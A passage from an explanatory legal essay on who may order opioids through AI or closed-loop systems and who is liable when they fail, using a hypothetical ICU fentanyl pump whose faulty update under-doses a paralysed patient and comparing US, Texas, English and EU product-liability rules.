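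Discrimination law is weakest in its enforcement. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot use the main federal law on race discrimination in funded programmes to challenge rules that merely have unequal effects. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give cases about unequal effects low priority. A patient harmed by a flawed score might therefore have to prove intentional discrimination, which is difficult if nobody meant to discriminate. No court appears to have applied the 2024 rule on decision tools to an intensive care algorithm.

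### Who may order opioids

Fentanyl, morphine and hydromorphone are Schedule II drugs in the United States, the most tightly controlled group that doctors can prescribe. Federal rules require a prescription issued for a legitimate medical purpose by an "individual practitioner", meaning a doctor or other individual authorized to prescribe. Pharmacies may not refill a Schedule II prescription, so each new supply needs a new one.

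A hospital drug order for immediate use at the bedside is not legally a prescription, but an individual practitioner must still make it. Under this rule, a doctor could order fentanyl at 20 to 80 micrograms an hour, adjusted to a stated pain score, and a closed-loop pump could set doses within that range. If the pump gave 100 micrograms an hour, or switched from fentanyl to hydromorphone, it would be acting without an order. The robot that cares for a patient at home could hand over a dose that a doctor had prescribed for use when needed, but it could not add an unprescribed dose.

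Utah has gone further with other drugs. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. It also covers only renewals, so a person has already decided that the patient should take the drug. The pilot is therefore very different from letting an AI system start an opioid infusion in intensive care.

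A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if the state has authorised it by statute and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Even if it became law, it probably would not by itself let AI prescribe opioids, because it amends the general law on prescription drugs, while the requirement for an individual practitioner comes from the controlled-drug rules.

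### Who pays for harm

Pham (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, describes liability for AI errors as complex because the clinician, the hospital and the developer may all have contributed. The patient usually has two kinds of claim. To claim for negligence, she must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this harmed her. To claim for product liability, she must show that a defective product harmed her, but in many places she does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

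Courts judge a doctor against what competent doctors would do. Neither following software nor ignoring it is a complete defence. If a tool became standard practice, a doctor who never looked at it might be negligent, but no court appears to have decided when a tool reaches that point. Under Texas law, a physician who withdraws life support under a directive is protected from civil liability unless the physician failed to use the care that an ordinarily prudent colleague would have used. A doctor who signed a program's recommendation without examining the patient could find it hard to show that they had used such care.

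A hospital generally has to pay for its employees' negligence, and it can be negligent itself, for example by buying an unsuitable system or failing to train staff. But software is not an employee, so if it makes a mistake and no person was careless, the patient may get no compensation under negligence law. Product liability therefore becomes more important as machines do more without human involvement.

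The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a device or supplied separately. The directive covers products marketed from December 9, 2026, and member states must have it in national law by then. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. National law still governs negligence, because in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI.

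### A pump that mistakes paralysis for comfort

Suppose the woman needs a paralysing drug while she is on the ventilator. A closed-loop pump is giving her 50 micrograms of fentanyl an hour and adjusting the dose based on a camera's reading of her face and movements. The pump normally ignores that reading in paralysed patients, but a software update at midnight disables this safeguard. The pump registers her stillness as comfort and cuts the dose by 10% every half hour. By 6 am she is getting 14 micrograms an hour. Her heart rate and blood pressure have risen, which the nurse has attributed to infection. The woman recovers, but she remembers the pain and develops post-traumatic stress disorder.

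The maker is the obvious defendant, since its update caused the fault. If the new EU directive applies, the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the pump was safe when it left the factory, because the maker still controls the updates. If another company wrote the faulty component, that company can be liable too. Under the older EU rules and England's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a maker has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. If that defence succeeds, the woman might have to prove that the maker tested the update carelessly.

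The date of sale could therefore decide the claim. A pump sold in November 2026 falls under the old EU rules, and the same model sold in January 2027 falls under the new ones. If a later update from the maker substantially modified the older pump, the pump might count as a new product, but no court has yet had to decide which updates qualify.

In the United States, the maker's liability depends largely on how the pump reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Devices that the FDA cleared because they resemble an existing product have much less protection. Even with a fully approved pump, the woman could argue that the maker broke a federal requirement, for instance by installing an update without the required FDA approval.

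The doctor's and nurse's responsibility is harder to assess. The doctor could have ordered a minimum dose, which would have limited the harm. A competent nurse might have suspected pain when a paralysed patient's pulse rose, but infection was a plausible explanation. The hospital would be responsible for both if it employed them, and for its own handling of the update, though small changes to the facts would change who is to blame.

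| Additional fact | Who is more exposed |
|---|---|
| The maker knew about the fault and gave no warning | The maker |
| The maker warned hospitals to turn off automatic dosing in paralysed patients, and managers did not tell staff | The hospital |
| The doctor read the warning and left automatic dosing on | The doctor, and the hospital as employer |
| An alarm warned of the falling dose, and the nurse silenced it without checking | The nurse, and the hospital as employer |

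Suppose a court values the harm at 100,000, in euros or dollars, and finds the maker 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. Under the new EU directive, the woman can recover the full sum from the maker, which may then claim 30,000 from the hospital if national law allows. In Texas, the maker could also have to pay the full sum because it is more than 50% responsible, while the hospital would owe only its 30,000. For larger claims, Texas caps damages against a single hospital for pain and suffering at $250,000, but the cap does not cover a product claim against the maker.

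The woman also has to show what she suffered. The EU directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so her post-traumatic stress disorder should qualify. Pain that left no lasting injury might not, depending on national law. A presumption that the pump was defective would not prove how much pain she was in. Her pulse, her blood pressure and the dose record would support her account, but the pump's log would contain no sign of pain for six hours.
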